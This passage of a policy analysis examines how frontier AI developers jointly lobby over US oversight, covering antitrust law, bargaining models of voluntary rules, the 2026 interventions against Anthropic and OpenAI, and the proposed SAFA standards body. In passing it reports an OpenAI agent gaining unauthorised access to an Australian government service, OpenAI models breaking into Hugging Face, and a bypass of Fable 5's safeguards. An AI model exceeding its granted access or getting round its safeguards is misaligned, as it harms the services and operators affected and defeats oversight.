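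The developers' published positions show where these problems would arise. In the five weeks up to mid-July 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models and compared the body he wanted to an existing one. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices US brokers under federal supervision. Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The table adds Meta and Microsoft, using the summary by Pielemeier and colleagues.

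| | Who would oversee models | Could it stop a release? | When it would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | A federal agency, possibly using private testers | Yes, for four kinds of severe risk | Before release, and afterwards if needed |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Not at first, but its reviews could later become a condition of selling a model | Up to 30 days before release |
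| Altman (OpenAI) | A US-led international forum | Indirectly, by limiting access to models and markets | Before release |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | The government, with help from company engineers | No | During training |
| Microsoft, in a 2023 paper | A new regulator that licenses models and large data centers | Yes, by refusing a license | Before deployment |

Axios found that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, the United States to lead, and the rules to cover only a small class of very capable models. A joint text could include all three points.

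A joint text would have to leave out who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from the first day, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. All three could sign a text saying that "an appropriate body" should "address" unacceptable risks, but officials would not learn from it whether that body should be able to stop a release. The text would probably also leave out who pays. Hassabis wants the leading labs to fund the new body, while Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund for outside evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

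Company policy can also differ from what a chief executive writes. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy agenda would make CAISI, the government's existing testing center, the central testing body, without addressing whether CAISI could halt a release. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an industry-funded body much like the one Hassabis describes, but would have developers certify their own models before a major release. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The differences matter because officials may adopt one of these proposals. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-style body for AI under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

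Microsoft would add another disagreement. In a 2023 paper, it called for licenses, which Hassabis's plan does not require at the start. But Microsoft might no longer insist on them, since the paper is three years old and the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who praised Hassabis's plan.

Meta would be much harder to include. Zuckerberg rejects the main point the other three leaders share, that models should be reviewed before release. He instead wants companies to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. A text from all five companies could perhaps ask for this early access, which might reveal some dangers sooner. But in August White House officials asked for models as close to public release as possible, so the companies would be offering something different from what the government wanted.

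These differences may help explain how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have produced a joint text in July. The June order had already made the review voluntary and limited its length, so the three companies did not have to settle their largest disagreements. This is an inference from their public positions, and nobody has reported what they said to each other.

Officials should therefore be careful about what they conclude from a joint text. If it does not mention a power to block releases, the signers may all oppose that power, or one of them may want it and have failed to persuade the others. Officials can find out by reading each company's own proposals. Anthropic has published a detailed one, but a smaller signer may never have published its views.

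### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell or when they sell it, but it lets them lobby the government together, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws to hold back trucking companies. In *Pennington* (1965), a small coal company complained that a union and the large mining companies had persuaded the labor secretary to set a high minimum wage for certain government coal contracts, which small mines struggled to pay. Although this was almost a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, the Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even when the companies intend to eliminate competition.

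The doctrine very probably covers joint edits to a White House draft, particularly when officials have asked for them. But it does not protect a "sham", in which companies use a government process to harm a competitor, for example by filing baseless lawsuits, and do not care about the outcome of the process.

Antitrust immunity for lobbying the government may not protect companies that write standards through a private body. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a private association's meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. Many states copied the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court still refused immunity because the vote took place in a private body whose members had commercial interests in the outcome. Developers would therefore face more legal risk writing a safety standard inside an industry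 body such as the Frontier Model Forum than sending edits to the White House.

Antitrust law also limits how much pressure developers can apply together. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC had stopped accepting court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers wanted a change in the law. Developers can jointly ask for a 14-day review, but an agreement to withhold all their models from government testers until they got it would be harder to defend.

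Voluntary frameworks raise another problem. If a law requires a 30-day wait, companies that wait are obeying the law. If the framework is voluntary, each company can still decide on its own to wait. But if three competitors promise each other that they will all wait, they have made a private agreement to delay their products. Noerr-Pennington protects their request to the government, but probably not that promise. Of the reasons to draft a voluntary rule together, assurance that competitors will also follow it is one of the best, but it carries the most legal risk.

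A lawsuit that four AI subscribers filed in September 2026 depends on this distinction. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown on September 12 and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei wanted such an exemption, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies could begin without one.

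Competitors may not be able to defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it makes people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh the claimed safety benefit against the loss of competition.

Fear of liability already limits what developers discuss. One example is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it, and had not discussed how to counter it. This gives developers another reason to send joint submissions, in which they can ask the government to require what they would be afraid to promise one another.

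### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress is considering an exemption. On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that cooperate on AI security risks by sharing information and assistance or by agreeing to delay or limit the training or release of a model. These risks include theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over a model. Before agreeing to delay or limit a model, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

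The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. This could be difficult because a delay that reduces a real risk can also give a company more time to earn money from its existing models. Even then, a court could stop them if the attorney general showed that their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

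*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the clause listing these practices applies only to information sharing. When companies agree to delay a model, the main protection is the requirement that they act only to reduce a security risk. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn that competitors had agreed to a delay.

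Joint submissions do not need the exemption, since Noerr-Pennington already covers them. The bill would matter more for the work before and after a submission. Competitors could compare test results more freely while drafting a threshold, and could later promise each other to follow a voluntary review. Google supports the bill partly for this reason. A Google executive says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, that the bill would help the industry "collaborate on much-needed standards and benchmarks".

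An antitrust exemption for AI developers has had a mixed reception in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, Huamani reported. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted the antitrust agencies to publish guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition.

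Guidance would be easier to change than a statute if it turned out badly. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). Just Security, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, argues that guidance is not enough because it would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. The September lawsuit supports that argument because subscribers, not the government, brought it.

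## How the threat of binding rules affects voluntary ones

A developer that turns down a voluntary rule may get a law instead. The more likely and costly that law is, the more the developer should be willing to accept voluntarily. The background threat is the chance that binding rules will follow if companies and the government fail to reach or keep a voluntary agreement. Much of the theory about this threat comes from pollution control, where governments have often offered companies agreements instead of laws.

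### What companies will pay to avoid a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models the bargain between a regulator and a polluting company or industry. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The company therefore accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the law's expected cost, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the probability that the law passes. The regulator accepts any agreement that is at least as good for society as waiting to see whether the law passes. Both can gain because a voluntary agreement can give companies more flexibility and reduce administrative costs (Segerson and Miceli, 1997, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*).

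In an invented example, one number, strictness, measures the strength of a rule. Each unit of strictness costs the companies $1 million and is worth $3 million to the public. A proposed law would set strictness at 60 and cost the companies another $20 million in filings, inspections and lost flexibility, for a total of $80 million.

If the law would cost the companies $80 million and has a 50% chance of passing, its expected cost is $40 million, and the companies will accept a voluntary rule with a strictness of up to 40. The government compares net gains. The law would bring the public $180 million in benefits, so its net gain would be $100 million, or $50 million on average given the 50% chance. Each unit of voluntary strictness brings a net gain of $2 million, so the government needs at least 25 units to match the law's expected gain.

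| Chance of the law | Average strictness with no agreement | Least the government needs | Most the companies accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 20% | 12 | 10 | 16 |

When the law is certain, the companies would accept a voluntary rule stricter than the law, because they would save the extra $20 million.

However, an agreement can satisfy both sides and still leave the public with less protection. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, a voluntary rule of 25 gives the public $75 million in benefits, while waiting for the law would give it $90 million on average. The government accepts 25 because it counts the companies' savings as a gain to society. If it ignored those savings, it would need 30. If it favored industry enough to count every dollar of company costs twice, it would accept 10.

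The model does not determine where in the range the two sides settle, which depends on their bargaining power. The government can get 40 if it can make a final offer, but the companies need to offer only 25 if they can make one. Co-drafting matters here because whoever proposes the wording has some influence over the outcome.

Lobbying against the law can weaken the voluntary standard more than helping to draft the standard can. Suppose the companies persuade enough legislators to cut the law's chance of passing from 50% to 20%. The companies will now accept no more than 16, below the government's previous minimum of 25, and the government will settle for as little as 10. The voluntary standard falls without any company editing it. In this example, the best drafting could only lower the rule from 40 to 25, so studying only the companies' edits would miss most of their influence.

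A developer that campaigns for a binding law makes that law more likely, which raises the voluntary standard its rivals will accept.

### Self-regulation that prevents a campaign

Companies can also act before anyone offers them an agreement. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must spend time and money to organise a campaign for regulation. In the model, companies can discourage the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile.

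Using the same numbers, suppose that a campaign costs consumers $60 million and has a 50% chance of producing the law. With no self-regulation, the campaign's expected benefit to consumers is $90 million, which is more than it costs, so they organise. But if the companies have already adopted a strictness of 20, consumers have $60 million of benefits without the law, and the law would add only $120 million. A 50% chance of that is worth $60 million, exactly what the campaign costs, so consumers have no reason to start it. The companies pay $20 million and avoid an expected cost of $40 million.

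Consumers also gain, because they receive $60 million instead of the average of $30 million that the campaign would have left them after costs. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, gives conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. But the amount companies offer depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If a campaign cost $30 million, the companies would have to adopt 40 to prevent it, and if it cost $90 million, they would not have to adopt any.

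The paper also reports evidence that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation had grown, which the economists measured by growth in membership of conservation groups. This supports the theory, but membership is an imperfect measure of the threat, because people who join conservation groups may also be customers, employees or neighbours who put pressure on a company directly, even with no prospect of a law.

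This model assumes that consumers can see what the companies have done, so it doesn't fit the unpublished White House framework well. People who don't know what the framework requires cannot judge whether campaigning for a law would gain them anything. Some may campaign for a law that would add little, and others may assume that the government has dealt with the problem when it hasn't.

### Objections to the models

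In both models, companies act voluntarily to avoid a law, but voluntary action could also lead to one. According to Tech Policy Press, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, remained worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory even after officials had rewritten the draft executive order to forbid mandatory licensing. His fear is reasonable because a voluntary review requires officials to hire testers, write benchmarks and set up secure computers, and once these exist, Congress can make the review compulsory at little extra cost. A company that expects this will accept less than the models predict, or may oppose the voluntary rule altogether.

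A government may also be unable to keep its side of the bargain. The White House cannot promise that Congress, a state legislature or the next president won't regulate developers. The companies may stop following the voluntary rule once the threat of a law has passed.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, questioned whether voluntary agreements take the place of a law that could have passed. Governments may turn to them because political opposition has already blocked stronger policies, such as environmental taxes. In a later article for general readers, Lyon called the sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious". If political opposition does explain the shift, a weak agreement doesn't necessarily show that officials bargained badly, because they may have had nothing to threaten the companies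 with.

The bargaining example also treats the industry as one company. But a law would apply to every company, so any one of them could leave its rivals to do the work of preventing it. Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that had to meet a shared target for cutting emissions or face a tax, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. They found that some companies would still take part even though others benefited without contributing.

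Suppose that three equal companies face a law with a total expected cost of $40 million, or about $13 million each. They can avoid the law if their voluntary rules reach a combined strictness of 20. Two of them can do this for $10 million each while the third does nothing. Neither wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse and its expected cost would rise to about $13 million.

This result is less reassuring for AI because a developer cannot make a rival's model safer by testing its own more, whereas a factory can make up for another factory's pollution by cutting more of its own. A developer that stays out may also release sooner and take customers from those that join. The two participants in this example do not face that loss.

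The law itself may also be a product of lobbying. In a model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. An AI developer could likewise help write a weak law, then look admirable and win customers by exceeding it.

### The binding alternatives in 2025 and 2026

By August 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

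SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable but lets the developer write most of them, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. To address this, ARI proposes holding every published framework to minimum federal standards.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, so negotiation weakened the binding rules too.

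Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bills like these are part of the background threat, because developers would have to obey them only if they passed. But developers have to obey a state law already in force whether or not they join a voluntary framework, so its requirements are the minimum under any agreement with the White House.

Federal action could remove the minimum requirements set by state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful challenge would weaken developers' existing obligations and make new state laws a less credible threat.

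Developers' support for replacing state laws with federal rules is also hard to interpret, because they could save money under either a stricter or a weaker federal rule. Suppose, using the earlier units, that state laws require a strictness of 20 and cost developers another $10 million because each state requires different paperwork. A single federal rule of 25 would save developers $5 million, and the public would gain $15 million. A federal rule of 5 would save developers $25 million, but the public would lose $45 million. A developer could sincerely call for "one national standard" in either case.

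The conditions developers attach to their support are therefore more informative than the support itself. Anthropic's condition is that a federal law replacing state laws be at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own proposal. This would exclude the rule of 5 if those measures were stricter than 5. A call for uniform rules without any minimum would allow it.

Developers also face binding rules abroad, which an agreement with Washington cannot prevent. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for a new AI regulator and security obligations for frontier developers, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a government service for Medicare statistics. The proposed duties include risk assessments, incident reports to the government and third-party evaluations, White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. A developer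 meeting these requirements in Australia could offer some of the results to the US government with little extra work.

### The June 2026 interventions

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act against a developer without a new law. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order calling for a voluntary framework, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

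Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. The government has reason not to publish details of a real weakness, but without them outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's account of how serious this one was.

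The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In a less public dispute, OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems it had identified, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

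The interventions probably made the voluntary review much harder to refuse, because a developer might reasonably expect officials to be quicker to use export controls on a model they had never been allowed to examine. Neither company was being punished for refusing the White House framework, which did not exist yet.

The size of this effect depends on what a developer expects to lose. Suppose it thinks refusing a review adds a one-in-four chance of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. Its expected loss is 4.5 days of sales, too little to justify delaying a launch by a month. The developer might still agree to the review if it could happen while the product was being finished, or if a sudden shutdown would drive away customers who had built their own services on the model.

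Cooperation also has to offer companies some protection from intervention. Anthropic said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with it for weeks before Fable 5's launch and had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, but the directive still came. In the earlier example, companies would accept a strictness of up to 40 to remove a 50% chance of an $80 million loss. If cooperating only reduced that chance to 30%, and they had to pay for the voluntary measures either way, they would accept no more than 16. A government that intervenes unpredictably can therefore get less from developers than one whose conditions are clear, even if it frightens them.

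ARI made a similar complaint in August, writing that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If the terms of a law are clear, as in Segerson and Miceli's model, a company knows what it is bargaining over. Export controls without published criteria give it a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, including on matters that have little to do with safety.

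### From a federal body to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' complaints about these interventions helped revive the idea of a formal overseer. In July, the administration was considering a plan, similar to Hassabis's proposal, for an AI regulator modelled on the brokers' regulator FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. Claims Journal reported that it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and developers who wanted more consistent treatment, and that it would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards.

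The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested on July 23 that industry and the administration could soon agree on an AI regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the order had reportedly stalled by late August. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, noted that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

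Accounts differ on why the draft was delayed. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) wrote that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (Li) attributed the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' opposition could have reduced support for the draft among officials.

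Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had earlier persuaded the White House to call off the May executive order. The shorter review in the June order fits the prediction that lobbying against oversight can weaken a voluntary rule, although Trump had objections of his own. The developers are also hard to treat as one bargaining party, since OpenAI supported the May order while Meta's chief executive was trying to stop it.

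Li, citing The Information, reported that after the federal plan stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Officials may have seen this as a way to avoid choosing between competing proposals. But it also let the three companies write the first draft of whatever the government might later adopt, and it removed any immediate prospect of a federal regulator if they failed to agree.

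OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

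According to Li, whose account of the plan is the fullest, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought lacked the resources to do enough testing alone.

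Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The group had also considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. People like these could give SAFA influence in both parties, but the group had not yet contacted some of those on its list.

SAFA's powers are much less clear than its tasks. In July, the leaders of all three companies wanted a single body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Stan found that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. FINRA can fine or expel a broker because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Without similar backing, SAFA could withdraw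 a certificate, but the developer could keep selling its model unless customers or the government cared about the certificate.

SAFA's coverage is also uncertain. Li reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough, judged by benchmarks it would set itself. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and argued that the dispute was over who writes the rules. His objection is stronger against SAFA than against the July edits, because no official could reject a threshold that favoured SAFA's founders.

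The bargaining model does not explain why the three companies continued after the threat of a federal regulator receded, since they could have waited if they wanted only to avoid a law. Public pressure may be a better explanation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September researchers leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned publicly that AI could kill people on a vast scale. As in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies may regulate themselves to head off a campaign that has only begun. They may also want assurance that their rivals will take the same precautions, or may be as worried as their leaders say they are.

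There was no public sign by early December 2026 that SAFA had launched, though the companies' target extends into 2027. But developers in Trump's nonbinding accord are due to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, probably before SAFA can certify any.

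## How the influence of a submission can be measured

A submission's influence is the difference between the final rule and the rule officials would have written without the submission. Nobody can observe the second rule, so researchers have to estimate it. For this reason, the political scientist Rachel Potter, quoted in Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, calls detecting the influence of lobbying "a notoriously elusive exercise."

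### Success and influence

Suppose several companies jointly ask for 20 changes to a draft framework and officials make 12 of them, a success rate of 60%. Officials may have already planned some of these changes, perhaps because their own lawyers had found the same mistakes. If they would have made 8 of the 12 anyway, the submission caused only 4 changes, or 20% of those requested.

The companies' gain from writing together is the difference between what their joint submission changed and what separate submissions would have changed. If separate submissions would have led to 3 of those 4 changes, the joint text added only one, or 5% of the changes the companies asked for.

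A company can raise its success rate by asking for things that officials already want to do. Such safe requests let lobbyists report a good record to their employers, and officials may be more willing to listen to a company that seems reasonable. But a company that gets 18 of 20 safe requests will look more powerful than one that gets 1 of 4 ambitious requests, even if only the ambitious request that succeeded changed an official's mind. Simple counts also give a corrected definition the same weight as the removal of a power to block releases.

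Counting changes can also hide the influence of companies that want nothing to change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 policy issues in the United States and found that 60% of recent lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. A company that opposes a new rule wins when policy stays the same, so this figure may make lobbyists look weaker than they are.

### Counting, comparing and tracing

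The simplest way to measure success is to list what each group requested and check whether the final rule includes it. Judge-Lord did this by hand for a random sample of US rules, recording whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. A human reader can recognise a request that officials granted in different words, but still cannot tell from the rule why they granted it.

Groups also choose when to lobby, which distorts comparisons between those that lobby hard and those that don't. Judge-Lord found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful, but suggested that groups' expectations of success may affect whether they campaign. If groups campaign mainly when they expect to lose, campaigns will look less effective than they are.

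Researchers can cover many more rules by having software compare texts. In *Die Macht der Informationen*, Klüver (2012) studied 56 legislative proposals by the European Commission and the 2,696 interest groups that had commented on them. A program called Wordfish placed each document on a line between two opposing positions, based on the frequency of its words. Klüver counted a group as successful if the official proposal or the final law was closer to the group's position than the Commission's preliminary draft had been.

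This measure treats small and large gains alike. If a draft sets a 30-day review, a company asks for 14 days and the final rule says 28, the company counts as successful, although it got only 2 of the 16 days it wanted. A program that counts words can also miss a change from "must" to "may", which could turn a duty into an option. Klüver checked the results against a survey in which 347 groups named their allies and opponents, and found that the program had placed about 80% of the groups correctly.

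Klüver also acknowledged that a group might get what it wanted by luck, because others had persuaded officials, and that groups might already have influenced the preliminary draft. Either problem can make a comparison of drafts misleading. The table gives three invented cases in which companies want the government to have less time to review a model.

| What happened | Review without company influence | Draft | Final rule | Visible cut | Companies' actual influence |
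|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials softened the draft because they expected objections | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days | None | 15 days |
| Officials proposed a long review so that they could later concede | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| Companies persuaded officials to reject another agency's request for more time | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days | None | 15 days |

In the first case, the comparison correctly shows that the submission changed nothing, but it misses that the companies had already got a shorter review before they wrote it. In the second, officials appear to give up half the review but get exactly what they wanted. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Potter's finding that US agencies use their power to insulate themselves strategically, which suggests that such behaviour is plausible. A draft may therefore already reflect the objections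 that officials expect.

Researchers can separate these cases through process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision from memos, emails, meeting records and interviews. If an internal memo showed that officials had chosen 30 days before they heard from the companies, the submission could not have been the cause. If officials instead wrote that they had wanted 45 days but feared a fight with developers, the memo would reveal influence that comparing published drafts could not.

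Notice and comment makes a submission's influence easier to trace because agencies explain their final rules in public. For example, Wells Fargo objected that the draft Volcker Rule, which limits how US banks trade for their own profit, would require banks to analyse their trades one at a time. The regulator replied that a number of commenters had raised this concern, and that it had replaced the phrase "purchase or sale" with a reference to a trading desk's "underwriting position" to address it. This is good evidence that comments changed the wording, but it does not show that the change depended on Wells Fargo's comment.

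Tracing is slow, so researchers can usually do it for only a few rules. The people they interview also have reasons to mislead them. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress clients, and officials may want to appear independent. Researchers studying the unpublished White House framework would have to rely on interviews, because they could not compare its drafts. Klüver had to drop six proposals from the EU study because the Commission had not published a preliminary draft.

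### What the rulemaking studies imply for joint submissions

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that business comments matter. It analysed more than 30 US agency rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters.

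If this pattern holds for AI, a private consultation should suit developers very well. When officials send a draft only to three companies, businesses send 100% of the comments. But the result is less useful for judging whether those companies should write together. Suppose that three developers and seven advocacy groups comment on a public draft. Businesses send 3 of the 10 comments, or 30%. If the developers combine theirs into one, businesses send 1 of 8, or 12.5%. Officials would be unlikely to conclude that industry had become less interested, so counting comments is a poor way to measure the influence of a joint submission.

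A study that examines only written comments may also credit them with influence that companies gained elsewhere, such as by making the same arguments in meetings with officials. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 proceedings in which the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials.

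*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines the closest parallel to lobbying the White House over a framework. It covers more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent for review to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rules, and changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied. The July edits fit that last pattern fairly well, since the companies had a draft that advocacy groups had never seen. However, the study covered binding rules that agencies had already written, and a change made during review may not be the one a company requested.

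Many studies of coalitions define the term too broadly to isolate the effect of joint submissions. Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, used the same 56 EU policy issues and found that groups' success depended on the relative size of their coalition and on how much attention the issue received. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect. Voltolini (2013), in *Book Review*, explains that Klüver's coalitions consist of all the groups that share a political goal, whether or not they coordinate. Developers that separately ask for a shorter review would therefore belong to the same coalition as developers that sign a joint text asking for one. The finding suggests that having many allies helps, but it does not show whether submitting jointly adds to that effect.

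It also suggests that a few large companies could lose to a much larger coalition on the other side. Being large would not help them if individual characteristics really make no difference. Officials can remove this disadvantage by consulting only the companies, because if nobody else can comment, a coalition of three is the largest.

Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions in US rulemaking were influential when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. A joint text from frontier developers could easily meet both conditions. The developers know more than most outsiders about how long a test takes, and by signing the text they show officials that they agree with it. But a joint text can hide disagreements, so officials may get consensus but less information.

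Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied jointly signed comments on nearly 350 US rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions made up of different kinds of organisations, but not those of coalitions dominated by business. This suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain more by persuading a consumer group or a university to sign a joint submission than by adding Microsoft.

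Dwidar's result may be consistent with the finding that business comments are influential. Yackee and Yackee compared business commenters with everyone else, while Dwidar compared different kinds of coalitions that signed joint comments. Companies may be influential in general without gaining more influence by signing together.

Comparing joint and separate submissions may also make joint ones look less effective than they are. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) studied about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at EU level, and found that groups were more likely to form coalitions if they feared for their influence or survival. If weak groups are more likely to form coalitions, those coalitions may fail often even when working together helps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are hardly weak, though they may have felt less secure in July 2026, soon after the government intervened against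 the first two.

Support from outside an industry can be less independent than it looks. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from large companies' charitable foundations. The sample included 892 companies, with about 16,000 comments, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received grants and commented at least once.

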